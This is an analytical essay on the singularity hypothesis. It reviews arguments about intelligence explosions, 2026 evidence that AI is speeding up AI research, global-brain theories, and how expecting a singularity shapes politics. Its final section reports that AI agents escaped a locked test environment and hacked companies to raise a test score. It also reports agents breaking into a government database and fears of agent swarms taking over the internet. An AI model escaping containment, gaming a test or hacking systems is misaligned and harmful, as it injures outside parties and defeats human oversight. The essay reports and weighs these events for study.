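In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the claim that intelligence will then grow through many orders of magnitude. Such growth is rare in any field, so he asks for unusually strong evidence, and Chalmers offers little. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference between Turing and an average person seemed to decide whether the result was a computer or "nothing of importance". Thorstad gives two replies, and both seem right. He says that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also says that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer,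 so the example gives no reason to think that design ability rises with intelligence.

Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks productivity falls because the problems get harder, not because of the researchers, so the same difficulty would hold back machines.

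But chips kept improving at the same rate throughout those years because companies put far more money and people into the research. No industry can multiply its human researchers forever, while a company can copy a machine researcher as often as its computers allow. Falling productivity therefore has to be weighed against growth in the number and quality of researchers, and Thorstad notes that even some of his opponents' models already include falling productivity.

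Copies need computers, though, which leads to his second objection, that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. For AI research, the slow step could be building factories, generating power or waiting for large experiments to finish. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, which most people would experience as a sudden break even though growth stayed finite.

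Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one such bottleneck. Many improvements to AI software help little in small training runs but a lot in huge ones. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would stay fixed, so these improvements would no longer gain value from larger runs as they did in the past. Davidson concedes this but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and he asks them to publish data that would test his guess.

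Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Limits certainly exist, but whether they rule out an intelligence explosion depends on how far away they are. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum possible intelligence.

The last objection concerns measurement. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves this way, even exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. For chess and Go, the result depends on the scale. Their rating system is logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying the odds of beating a given opponent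 by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. In a similar example from Hutter, a chess program's score, I, approaches 1, which represents perfect play, and so cannot explode. Rescaling the score to 1/(1 − I) makes it go to infinity as the play becomes perfect, without changing how the program plays.

Neither scale is the correct one, but researchers can check the effect on something people care about, such as how long it takes to produce the next system. On that question, Thorstad has shown that Chalmers's argument does not establish sustained growth to AI++, but he has not shown that growth will stop near the human level. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

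### AI research in 2026

If the proportionality thesis holds for today's systems, better models should make the next models arrive sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data about models, computing power and staff. The team worked for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

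These estimates are uncertain. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which bears directly on Thorstad's case. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks too.

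The doubling in Anthropic's speed of progress in late 2025 may have come from training models to reason at length, rather than from AI assistants. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that still gets new posts, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Nobody credited AI assistants then, because they were not good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, each company's progress sped up once, whereas a feedback loop would keep speeding it up.

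METR's November analysis of OpenAI uses a different measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that word, so a probability of one half gives 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39. The average loss per word over a long text is the model's log-perplexity, and lower is better.

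Pachocki (2026) published these figures for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They were measured on a sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) a model gives to the right next piece of code used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

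That is a sharp change, but the slope changed only once. An intelligence explosion would make the slope keep getting steeper, and less than a year of data since the change is too little to show that. The change may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used the larger computers that had since become available. gw does not insist that this is true, but treats it as the explanation that others have to improve on.

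Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a December 5 METR note that tries to explain the opposite mismatch, a break in the loss that does not appear in two broad capability indices. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

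Improving AI may also depend less on clever design than Good supposed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI can help collect and filter data, so a feedback loop is still possible, but it would depend partly on the supply of good text.

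The sceptics' best current evidence comes from AI's performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, and compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The actual length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. METR's doubling applies to well-defined tasks, so it can be true alongside Naam's findings. AI may speed up the parts of research that have clear answers while the pace of human work still limits the rest.

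The 2026 evidence gives good support to the first step in Chalmers's argument, since AI very probably helps people build better AI. There is little evidence yet on whether the gains from one generation to the next are constant, growing or shrinking.

### Which readings need an explosion

Eden found acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity in careful accounts of the singularity, and together these describe something close to a full explosion. Good's prediction that human intelligence would be left far behind requires one. So does Vinge's horizon, at least as a sudden event, because people who had 49 years to get used to each new generation of machines could revise their plans as they went. Chalmers's questions about how humans should live in a world with AI++, including whether to upload themselves into computers, require AI++ to exist but not to arrive quickly. Kurzweil's account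 requires long exponential growth, but it doesn't require machines to leave people behind, since he expects the two to merge.

Machines could make people redundant with much less than an intelligence explosion. In the halving case, no explosion occurs, but the machines still end up 21 percent better than the best human designers. If they were that much better at most work, and cheap, employers would have little reason to hire people. Mathematicians began to fear this in 2026, although no AI++ existed. The same modest lead could also slowly reduce human influence over the economy and the state. Naam's data matter more to these readings of the singularity than any theory of recursive improvement does, because they concern how much real work machines can do.

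Korotayev's turning point, Borders's networked society and Utiuzh's unpredictable meanings do not depend on an intelligence explosion or superior machines. Jedlička's version requires only that enough people expect a singularity, and those who call the singularity a religion or an ideology are also describing people who believe in it. Evidence affects these readings through how people interpret it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic led many readers to expect full self-improvement sooner, although they had not seen most of the evidence behind the assessment.

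## Could society itself, and not a machine, be what changes beyond recognition?

In Chalmers's argument, each machine designs the next, and people mainly build the first one. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on a rich and constant exchange with the outside world through the senses and action, which a machine improving itself in isolation would lack. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the global brain. A singularity would then be a change in the whole network, and no single part of it would have to be superhuman.

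Heylighen's conclusion goes further than his argument. He gives a good reason to think that a machine needs contact with the world to become superintelligent, but not that people must always be part of the network that provides it. Engineers can give a machine cameras, robots or an internet connection, and the AI systems of 2026 already search the web, run programs and talk with huge numbers of people.

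### The global brain

The idea of a global brain is older than the internet. Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces it through writers such as Herbert Spencer, who compared society to an organism, and H. G. Wells, who in the 1930s imagined a "World Brain" that would put all human knowledge within everyone's reach. Heylighen calls the global brain a metaphor, but he has also based forecasts on it. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he predicted that the coming decades would bring an automated distribution network, an immune system for computers and a global consensus about values and standards. Robotic warehouses and automatic virus detection roughly fit the first two predictions, but the world is nowhere near a consensus about values.

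Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, also treat society as a superorganism, but they expect people, machines and mixtures of the two to hold many different worldviews and form loose coalitions when it suits them. Treating society as a superorganism can therefore lead to a forecast of either consensus or radical pluralism, so the forecast depends mostly on other assumptions.

The American philosopher Susan Schneider has put the idea into premises that people can check. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues roughly as follows:

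1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which means that it either surpasses people in everything or far surpasses them in some abilities while remaining worse at others.
2. One or more such systems spread across the internet, link up with the leading apps and search engines, and form a global brain.
3. People exchange information with this system in both directions, through phones, wearable devices or brain implants.
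4. People who do this become part of the global brain.

Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She finds the second hard to judge, because a global brain could have hidden capacities, but expects it to come true within five to ten years. A phone is enough to satisfy the third premise, so her argument does not depend on brains being directly connected, the scenario that interests the philosopher Slavoj Žižek.

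The last step is the doubtful one. A wheat farmer exchanges information with the world market by watching prices and deciding how much to plant, but that doesn't make the market a brain. Schneider's definition does require more than feedback. A global brain must have abilities like attention and memory, and either an organisation controls it (a "leashed in" global brain) or it sets its own goals (an autonomous one). A leashed global brain might be little more than Google with better software, whereas an autonomous one would be something new.

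Ordinary social theory can already explain how a society does things that none of its members understands. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin, whose price rises when it becomes scarce, so that manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing what caused the shortage. This explanation doesn't require the market to have a goal. Calling the network a mind would add something if the network pursued a goal that no person or company in it had chosen, and found another route when somebody blocked the first. Schneider expects this of an autonomous global brain but doesn't offer a case. Her most striking example of rogue behaviour, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage, involves a single system.

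The metaphor also obscures a disagreement about freedom. Heylighen expects the superorganism to increase freedom and diversity, while Schneider points out that cells lose freedom of action when they join a body. Both can happen at once. Drivers give up choosing which side of the road to use, and in return they can cross a country safely. Whether people gain from such an exchange depends on who makes the rules. Comparing people to brain cells doesn't help us judge whether they gain, because brain cells have no interests of their own.

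### Human purpose inside the network

Cadell Last, another theorist of the global brain, asks what purpose people would have in such a network. In *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (2017), he suggested that robots and AI could disrupt work on a large scale by about 2020 to 2025, and that this pointed to a "global metasystem", a form of control beyond markets and nation-states. At the end of 2025, unemployment was still low in most rich countries and no such metasystem existed.

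His philosophical argument does not depend on those dates. *Cosmic Evolutionary Philosophy and a Dialectical Approach to Technological Singularity* (Last, 2018) begins with Copernicus, who moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin, who placed humans among the animals, and Freud, who argued that people are not masters of their own minds. Each of these ideas made it harder to believe that the universe has a special place for human purposes, and superintelligence could make it harder still.

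Last calls his response dialectical because he thinks ideas and the world keep remaking each other. People reject some part of the world, imagine an alternative and act on it, and the results change what they can imagine next. One of his examples is Kurzweil, whose hope of immortality Last connects with the fear of death. Last thinks such visions can mobilise whole communities, including the people now building AI. If their work produced a singularity, a human wish would be one of its causes.

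On this account, no outside source gives people their purposes. Last says that people in early agricultural societies took God as their foundation, modern people the laws of nature, and more recent critics social power. He says each group thought its foundation had existed before anyone believed in it. He expects these shared certainties to break down as a singularity approaches, and people to create more and more rival visions. Any unity the network had would have to come from its members' actions.

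This improves on Heylighen's picture of people as nerve cells because it includes people's hopes. Last also speculates, without evidence, that observers might one day help bring about the laws of physics. The bigger gap in his account is that it doesn't settle who counts as an observer. Human purposes stay at the centre of history as long as only humans act on ideals, but if machines come to choose goals and act on them, the same account would fit a history centred on machines.

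### A society without middlemen

Max Borders's *The Social Singularity* (2018) is more practical. Bates (2018), in a sympathetic review titled *Should we look forward to the Social Singularity?*, writes that Borders expects mass adoption of secure networks to transform how people organise themselves at some point. Borders thinks direct coordination between people will replace many of the "mediating structures" that society now relies on, such as hierarchical firms, banks, centralised schools, the mainstream media and national governments.

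The main tool is the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement when its conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no bank or court has to administer the agreement. People who contribute earn digital tokens. Borders hopes such contracts will let strangers pay for public goods together, and that governments will eventually have to grant a right of exit. People could then leave one system of health insurance or schooling for another without moving house, taking with them the money they would have paid in tax.

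Bates notes that Borders mixes what he wants with what he expects, so the book is hard to judge as a forecast. Parts of it can still be compared with what has happened since. In 2018 Bates could not think of an example of a public good that people had paid for in this way. Three years later, more than 17,000 people pooled over $40 million in cryptocurrency in about a week to bid for an early printed copy of the US Constitution. This showed how quickly strangers could raise money without a bank. But they needed a conventional legal entity to place the bid, and they lost the auction.

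The right of exit has made some progress through state legislation rather than blockchains. Since 2022 Arizona has let any family spend public education money on private schooling, which is close to what Borders wanted.

His prediction about middlemen has proved the least accurate. Bates's example of a successful challenge to the old order is Uber, which got around the rules that protected taxi firms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe the software that replaced the regulated taxi as optimising for the goals of the company's leadership. Schneider puts Google's share of search activity at about 92 percent and describes how hard it is to avoid the company's other services. Newspapers and broadcasters did lose much of their influence, as Borders expected, but the networks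 that weakened them became bigger middlemen. A few platforms now decide much of what people see, because people gain most from joining the network that everyone else uses.

AI agents could strengthen hierarchy further. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose fidelity as they pass through layers of managers. With AI, he predicted, perhaps millions of agents will readily obey an executive's orders. Ball reportedly also expects AI to dissolve society's mediating institutions, much as Borders expects networks to do, but he foresees "AI as governments" in their place.

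### A singularity in the past

In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity has already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. He thought it was over by the end of 1918. (In physics, an observer's past light-cone contains every event that could have affected the observer.)

Shalizi lists what people expect of a singularity and argues that each item has already happened, without fitting a hyperbolic curve to history. Technology grew fast and unpredictably, distance mattered less, people became bound up with machines, and their surroundings, minds and social organisation changed profoundly. The period also produced "vast, inhuman distributed systems" that process information, namely markets and modern bureaucracies. Shalizi says these are indifferent to people, including the people who make them up. He does not consider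 them intelligent in any familiar sense and avoids saying that they have purposes; the closest he comes is to describe a "drive" to expand.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example, taken from the historian William Cronon, that involved no superhuman intelligence. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Farrell and Shalizi call such a grade a coarse-graining, a simplified description that leaves out most of the detail so that large numbers of people can coordinate. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor lot into a better grade. The farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to fight a system that looked purely technical.

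The economic historian Brad DeLong supports Shalizi's view of the scale of the change, saying that even in the oldest professions, the rhythm of working life today would be almost unrecognisable to our ancestors. But he divides the history into a stage from 1750 to 1870 and another from 1870 to 2010, and Shalizi himself wrote with Farrell in 2026 that AI is a further stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". Both accounts are hard to reconcile with an event that ended in 1918. It is also strange to describe a change that takes between one and three centuries as a point.

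The industrial revolution fits von Neumann's idea of a singularity, since human affairs did not continue in their earlier form, but it doesn't fit Vinge's. Nobody in 1750 could have foreseen the world of 1918, because there were too many inventions and their effects combined. But a person from 1750 could have learned to live in that world, as millions of villagers did when they moved to industrial cities. Greater minds than ours might produce a world that newcomers could never learn to understand, and the industrial revolution is no precedent for that.

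### Language models as social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) extends Shalizi's comparison to AI. Cultural technologies, such as writing and print, give people access to what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets and elections, condense the knowledge and choices of many people into something others can act on, like a price or an election result. Large models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

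A paper from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the same comparison but applies the opposite label. It classes markets, bureaucracies and machines as artificial intelligences because they all reduce reality to narrow inputs and look for patterns in them. The comparison holds whether we call all three intelligent or none of them, so it can't settle whether AI systems have minds.

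It is more useful for practical questions. Statistical models work less well in rare situations than in common ones, so people with unusual needs may suffer from AI as they have long suffered from official categories. Farrell and colleagues ask who will gain power from AI and whether it will make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy and markets would. These effects don't require superintelligence, so someone who thinks only about its arrival could easily overlook them.

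The same article makes a riskier claim, that scaling up large models will not turn them into intelligent agents. Companies have since made agents out of them by training them on tasks and giving them tools. The claim may still be true of scaling alone, but it is no longer very reassuring. James Evans, one of the article's four authors, now writes about societies of agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and then combine the results. They expect hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions. An AI system can be both an agent and part of a social technology, just as a tax inspector is both a person and part of a bureaucracy.

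Evans and his co-authors think the next intelligence explosion will be social, because earlier ones were. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions do more than their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not grasp what the accounts did for the economy.

They also cite an experiment on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On hard problems, these models simulate a debate among several points of view. When the researchers amplified the debate, they found it accounted for the models' advantage in accuracy. Models that developers had rewarded only for correct answers began to simulate debates without being taught to. This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it also suggests that the disagreement doesn't require several people. If a single model can argue with itself, a society of machines with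 no human members could have many of the benefits of a society.

### Institutions without people

If society has already come through one singularity, perhaps it can come through another. Farrell and colleagues point to how people controlled earlier social technologies by building institutions such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banks. They stress that none of these institutions appeared by itself. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. In Maoist China, more than 30 million people starved after the central authorities took grain on the basis of exaggerated provincial harvest statistics. Shalizi dates the end of the earlier singularity to 1918, the year a world war ended. Past experience shows that societies can adapt over several generations and with terrible suffering, but that offers little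 reassurance if the next change takes ten years.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that markets and states have always depended on people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. This gave ordinary people some power, since they could strike, refuse an order or leak a document. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, DeLong quotes a passage arguing that "we eke out freedom" by setting these monsters against one another, for example by using democracy to hold bureaucrats accountable. That works only while the institutions depend on people. If AI agents did the work, the institutions could keep running after most people had lost their leverage, which is one way gradual disempowerment could happen.

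Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can simply take over a bureaucracy. Officials have to choose between aims that cannot be measured on the same scale, as the US Work Projects Administration did when it weighed stimulating the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. No algorithm can find the correct answer to such a choice. Farrell and Shalizi also expect junior officials to manipulate AI reports, as Chinese officials already manipulate statistics. These are good reasons to think that an automated bureaucracy would work badly, but weaker reasons to think that governments will keep human officials. Humans have no correct answer to such choices either, and a ruler might well accept worse decisions in exchange for staff who never refuse orders.

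Evans and colleagues say that humans will "remain in the loop". They want AI systems with different values to check one another, so that a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. Their model is the courtroom, which works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, no matter who fills them. But if it doesn't matter who fills a role, the institution has no reason of its own to choose a human. Veitas and Weinbaum similarly think that society as a whole depends much more on how its members interact than on what those members are. If they are right, courts, companies and ministries could look familiar long after people had stopped running them, and keeping people on juries would require a law that jurors must be human.

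## Can the expectation of a singularity transform society before it arrives?

Farrell, Evans and their colleagues ask how institutions might cope once AI does much of their work. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the biggest disruption could come earlier, while people are still waiting for the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) defines a social singularity as "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". Such a society acts as if machines were already crossing the threshold, or assumes they will. Other authors use "social singularity" differently, so it helps to call this version the anticipatory social singularity.

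Under Jedlička's fairly demanding criterion, the reaction to an expected singularity must become strong enough, and reach far enough into institutions, to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI. Protest, backlash and slow regulation are not enough. A parliament's ban on very large training runs would count if its members feared a runaway process, even if that fear turned out to be mistaken. The same ban would not count if they passed it because the power grid couldn't carry the load, since they would not be acting on an expected singularity.

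He developed the idea while criticising writers on gradual disempowerment. In his view, they describe people losing their influence step by step with little resistance. He says they trace how one harm makes the next one worse but leave out the reactions that could interrupt the process.

### How a belief can make itself true

Jedlička starts from the Thomas theorem. The sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1928 that people's beliefs about a situation have real consequences because people act on them. Twenty years later Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to do things that make it true. In the standard example, depositors who believe a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

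Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans, so it can cover everything it owes. The loans fall due over many years, and if the bank has to sell them quickly, buyers pay only 70 cents on the dollar. Then a false rumour spreads that the bank is failing. If depositors withdraw $21 million, the bank loses money on the loans it sells but can still cover its remaining debts. If they withdraw $22 million, it has to sell $17.1 million of loans to raise the missing $12 million, which leaves it with $77.9 million in loans and $78 million in debts. From that point, even a depositor who knows the rumour was false has good reason to withdraw.

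The belief that a bank will fail can make it fail, because the bank's survival depends directly on what its depositors do. Public belief can't make a training method work in the same way. It can only bring in money, recruits and political support, and these won't get the method past a hard limit if it has one.

AI companies in a race, like depositors in a bank run, hurry because others might get there first. If enough people in companies and governments accept Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else get there first, nobody will seriously try one, and the argument will look correct whether or not a ban could have worked.

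Jedlička also draws on performativity, the idea that a theory or model can help create what it describes. Moore's law is a familiar example. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, and chip makers later planned their research to keep to that schedule. Kurzweil's dates could similarly affect people who build companies around them.

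### From belief to organised action

Beliefs about AI have political effects once people organise around them. Jedlička's historical example is Karl Marx, who predicted a conflict between workers and owners. Workers' movements acted on the prediction, and their opponents organised against them. With AI, Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, so they may organise more effectively than the machine-breakers of the nineteenth century. Jedlička adds that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it.

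Some early decisions are hard to undo, which economists call lock-in. When the British Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges in 1846, it set a standard that later builders had to work with. Jedlička thinks that early choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models' weights, could shape later systems in the same way. Expecting a singularity affects when people make these choices. A government that writes rules out of fear of superintelligence may commit its successors to rules for a kind of machine that nobody builds.

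The same expectation can also lead to different decisions in different countries. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter laws and stronger social security with China's tight state control and the largely voluntary approach of the United States. An anticipatory break could therefore happen in one country but not another, and a government considering restraint would have to ask what its rivals expected.

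His last two mechanisms, attachment and reactance, are psychological. People form attachments to whatever responds to them. He cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. People attached to an AI companion might defend AI politically. Reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat, could turn people against AI if a system monitors them or tells them what to do.

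Both are reactions to machines that people already live with. The same is true of the Luddites, another of Jedlička's examples, who in 1811 and 1812 attacked machines that were already threatening their livelihoods. Such cases support his complaint that smooth forecasts leave out resistance, but they offer little support for his more original claim that people will transform society because of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

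### Why the prediction may defeat itself

Jedlička points out that a prediction of the singularity can prevent it. Suppose experts warn that AI will get out of control by 2030 unless somebody slows the research. Governments believe them and slow it, and 2030 passes without a disaster. The experts were right about what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can observe that. Programmers had this problem after January 1, 2000. They had spent years repairing software that could not handle the new date. Few systems failed, and people still disagree about how many of the repairs were necessary.

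In a bank run, fear of the bank failing causes it to fail, because each depositor can escape alone by withdrawing their money. Fear of a singularity can prevent one only if frightened people can act together to address its cause.

They must also believe that they can still stop the singularity. This is a problem for Jedlička's definition, which includes societies that treat the singularity as inevitable. People who are sure it will come have reasons to prepare for it, profit from it or get there first, but no reason to try to prevent it.

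Even a successful warning might only postpone the singularity. If restraint worked, nothing dramatic would happen, and voters would start asking what it was for. They might then drop it while the danger remained. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the singularity would come anyway, or that the authorities might crush a revolt and strengthen their position for decades.

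### What people acted on in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The incident makes the politics of 2026 hard to interpret, because almost everyone who warned about future AI after it could also point to something that had already happened.

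A week later, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. In the text, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they warn that AI progress could speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This warning combines Good's explosion with Vinge's horizon, though the letter doesn't use the word "singularity". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". The letter therefore shows people acting on an expected singularity.

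The letter also shows how expected dangers become mixed with present ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained about the phrase "emerging risks" because he suspected that readers would think of models breaking into other companies, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it because it let people sign without agreeing about the danger. The signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case anyone needed them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it did not by itself change the pace of anyone's work.

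Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own next generation. The second is the July incident. He concedes that it hurt nobody and cost little, but he uses it as evidence for his fear that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

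In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he would rather not wait for more evidence. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and argues that legislators will act too late if they wait until the harm is obvious.

His September plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a law. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would be a rule specifically against an intelligence explosion. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he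 doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Some of this has happened. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

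Amodei may also have a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in front can gain if everyone slows down. That doesn't make Amodei's fear insincere, but it makes it harder to tell how much of his plan the fear explains. Altman's support for limits looks more reluctant, since Stanciuc reports that he calls himself a natural-born accelerationist and describes backing a cap as a regretful conclusion. But Altman may have a commercial motive too, because Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, and a company that is behind can benefit from a limit on the leader.

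In September, the state legislators who sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called the recent hacking and cheating by AI agents a warning shot and asked AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify. They believe coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

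That statement shows what the sponsors thought in September, but their legislatures may have voted for other reasons. The July incident can't explain either law, because California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's governor had signed that state's a month earlier. The California law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Legislators were anticipating a disaster larger than any that AI had caused, but such a disaster doesn't require superintelligence. The law changed how California governs AI, mainly by making companies disclose more, but it doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI.

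The lawsuit of November 12 combines present and expected harm more openly. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask a California court to stop five AI developers. They first list things AI agents have already done, such as breaking into an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. "This is just the beginning," they write, and they describe a coming "runaway process" in which AI becomes superhumanly powerful and escapes human control.

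The plaintiffs' case needs both kinds of harm. California's unfair-competition law lets private parties sue only if they have already lost money or property, so the plaintiffs need present injuries. But a few break-ins would be unlikely to persuade a judge to freeze a whole industry, so they also need the runaway process. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and superintelligence development among the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. The plaintiffs' publicity emphasized more concrete dangers. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) is about bioweapons and cyberattacks.

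Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is the executives' own predictions. The plaintiffs quote Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. This is close to what Jedlička means by a self-defeating prediction, because the people who forecast the danger gave their opponents the argument for stopping them. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny published its report.

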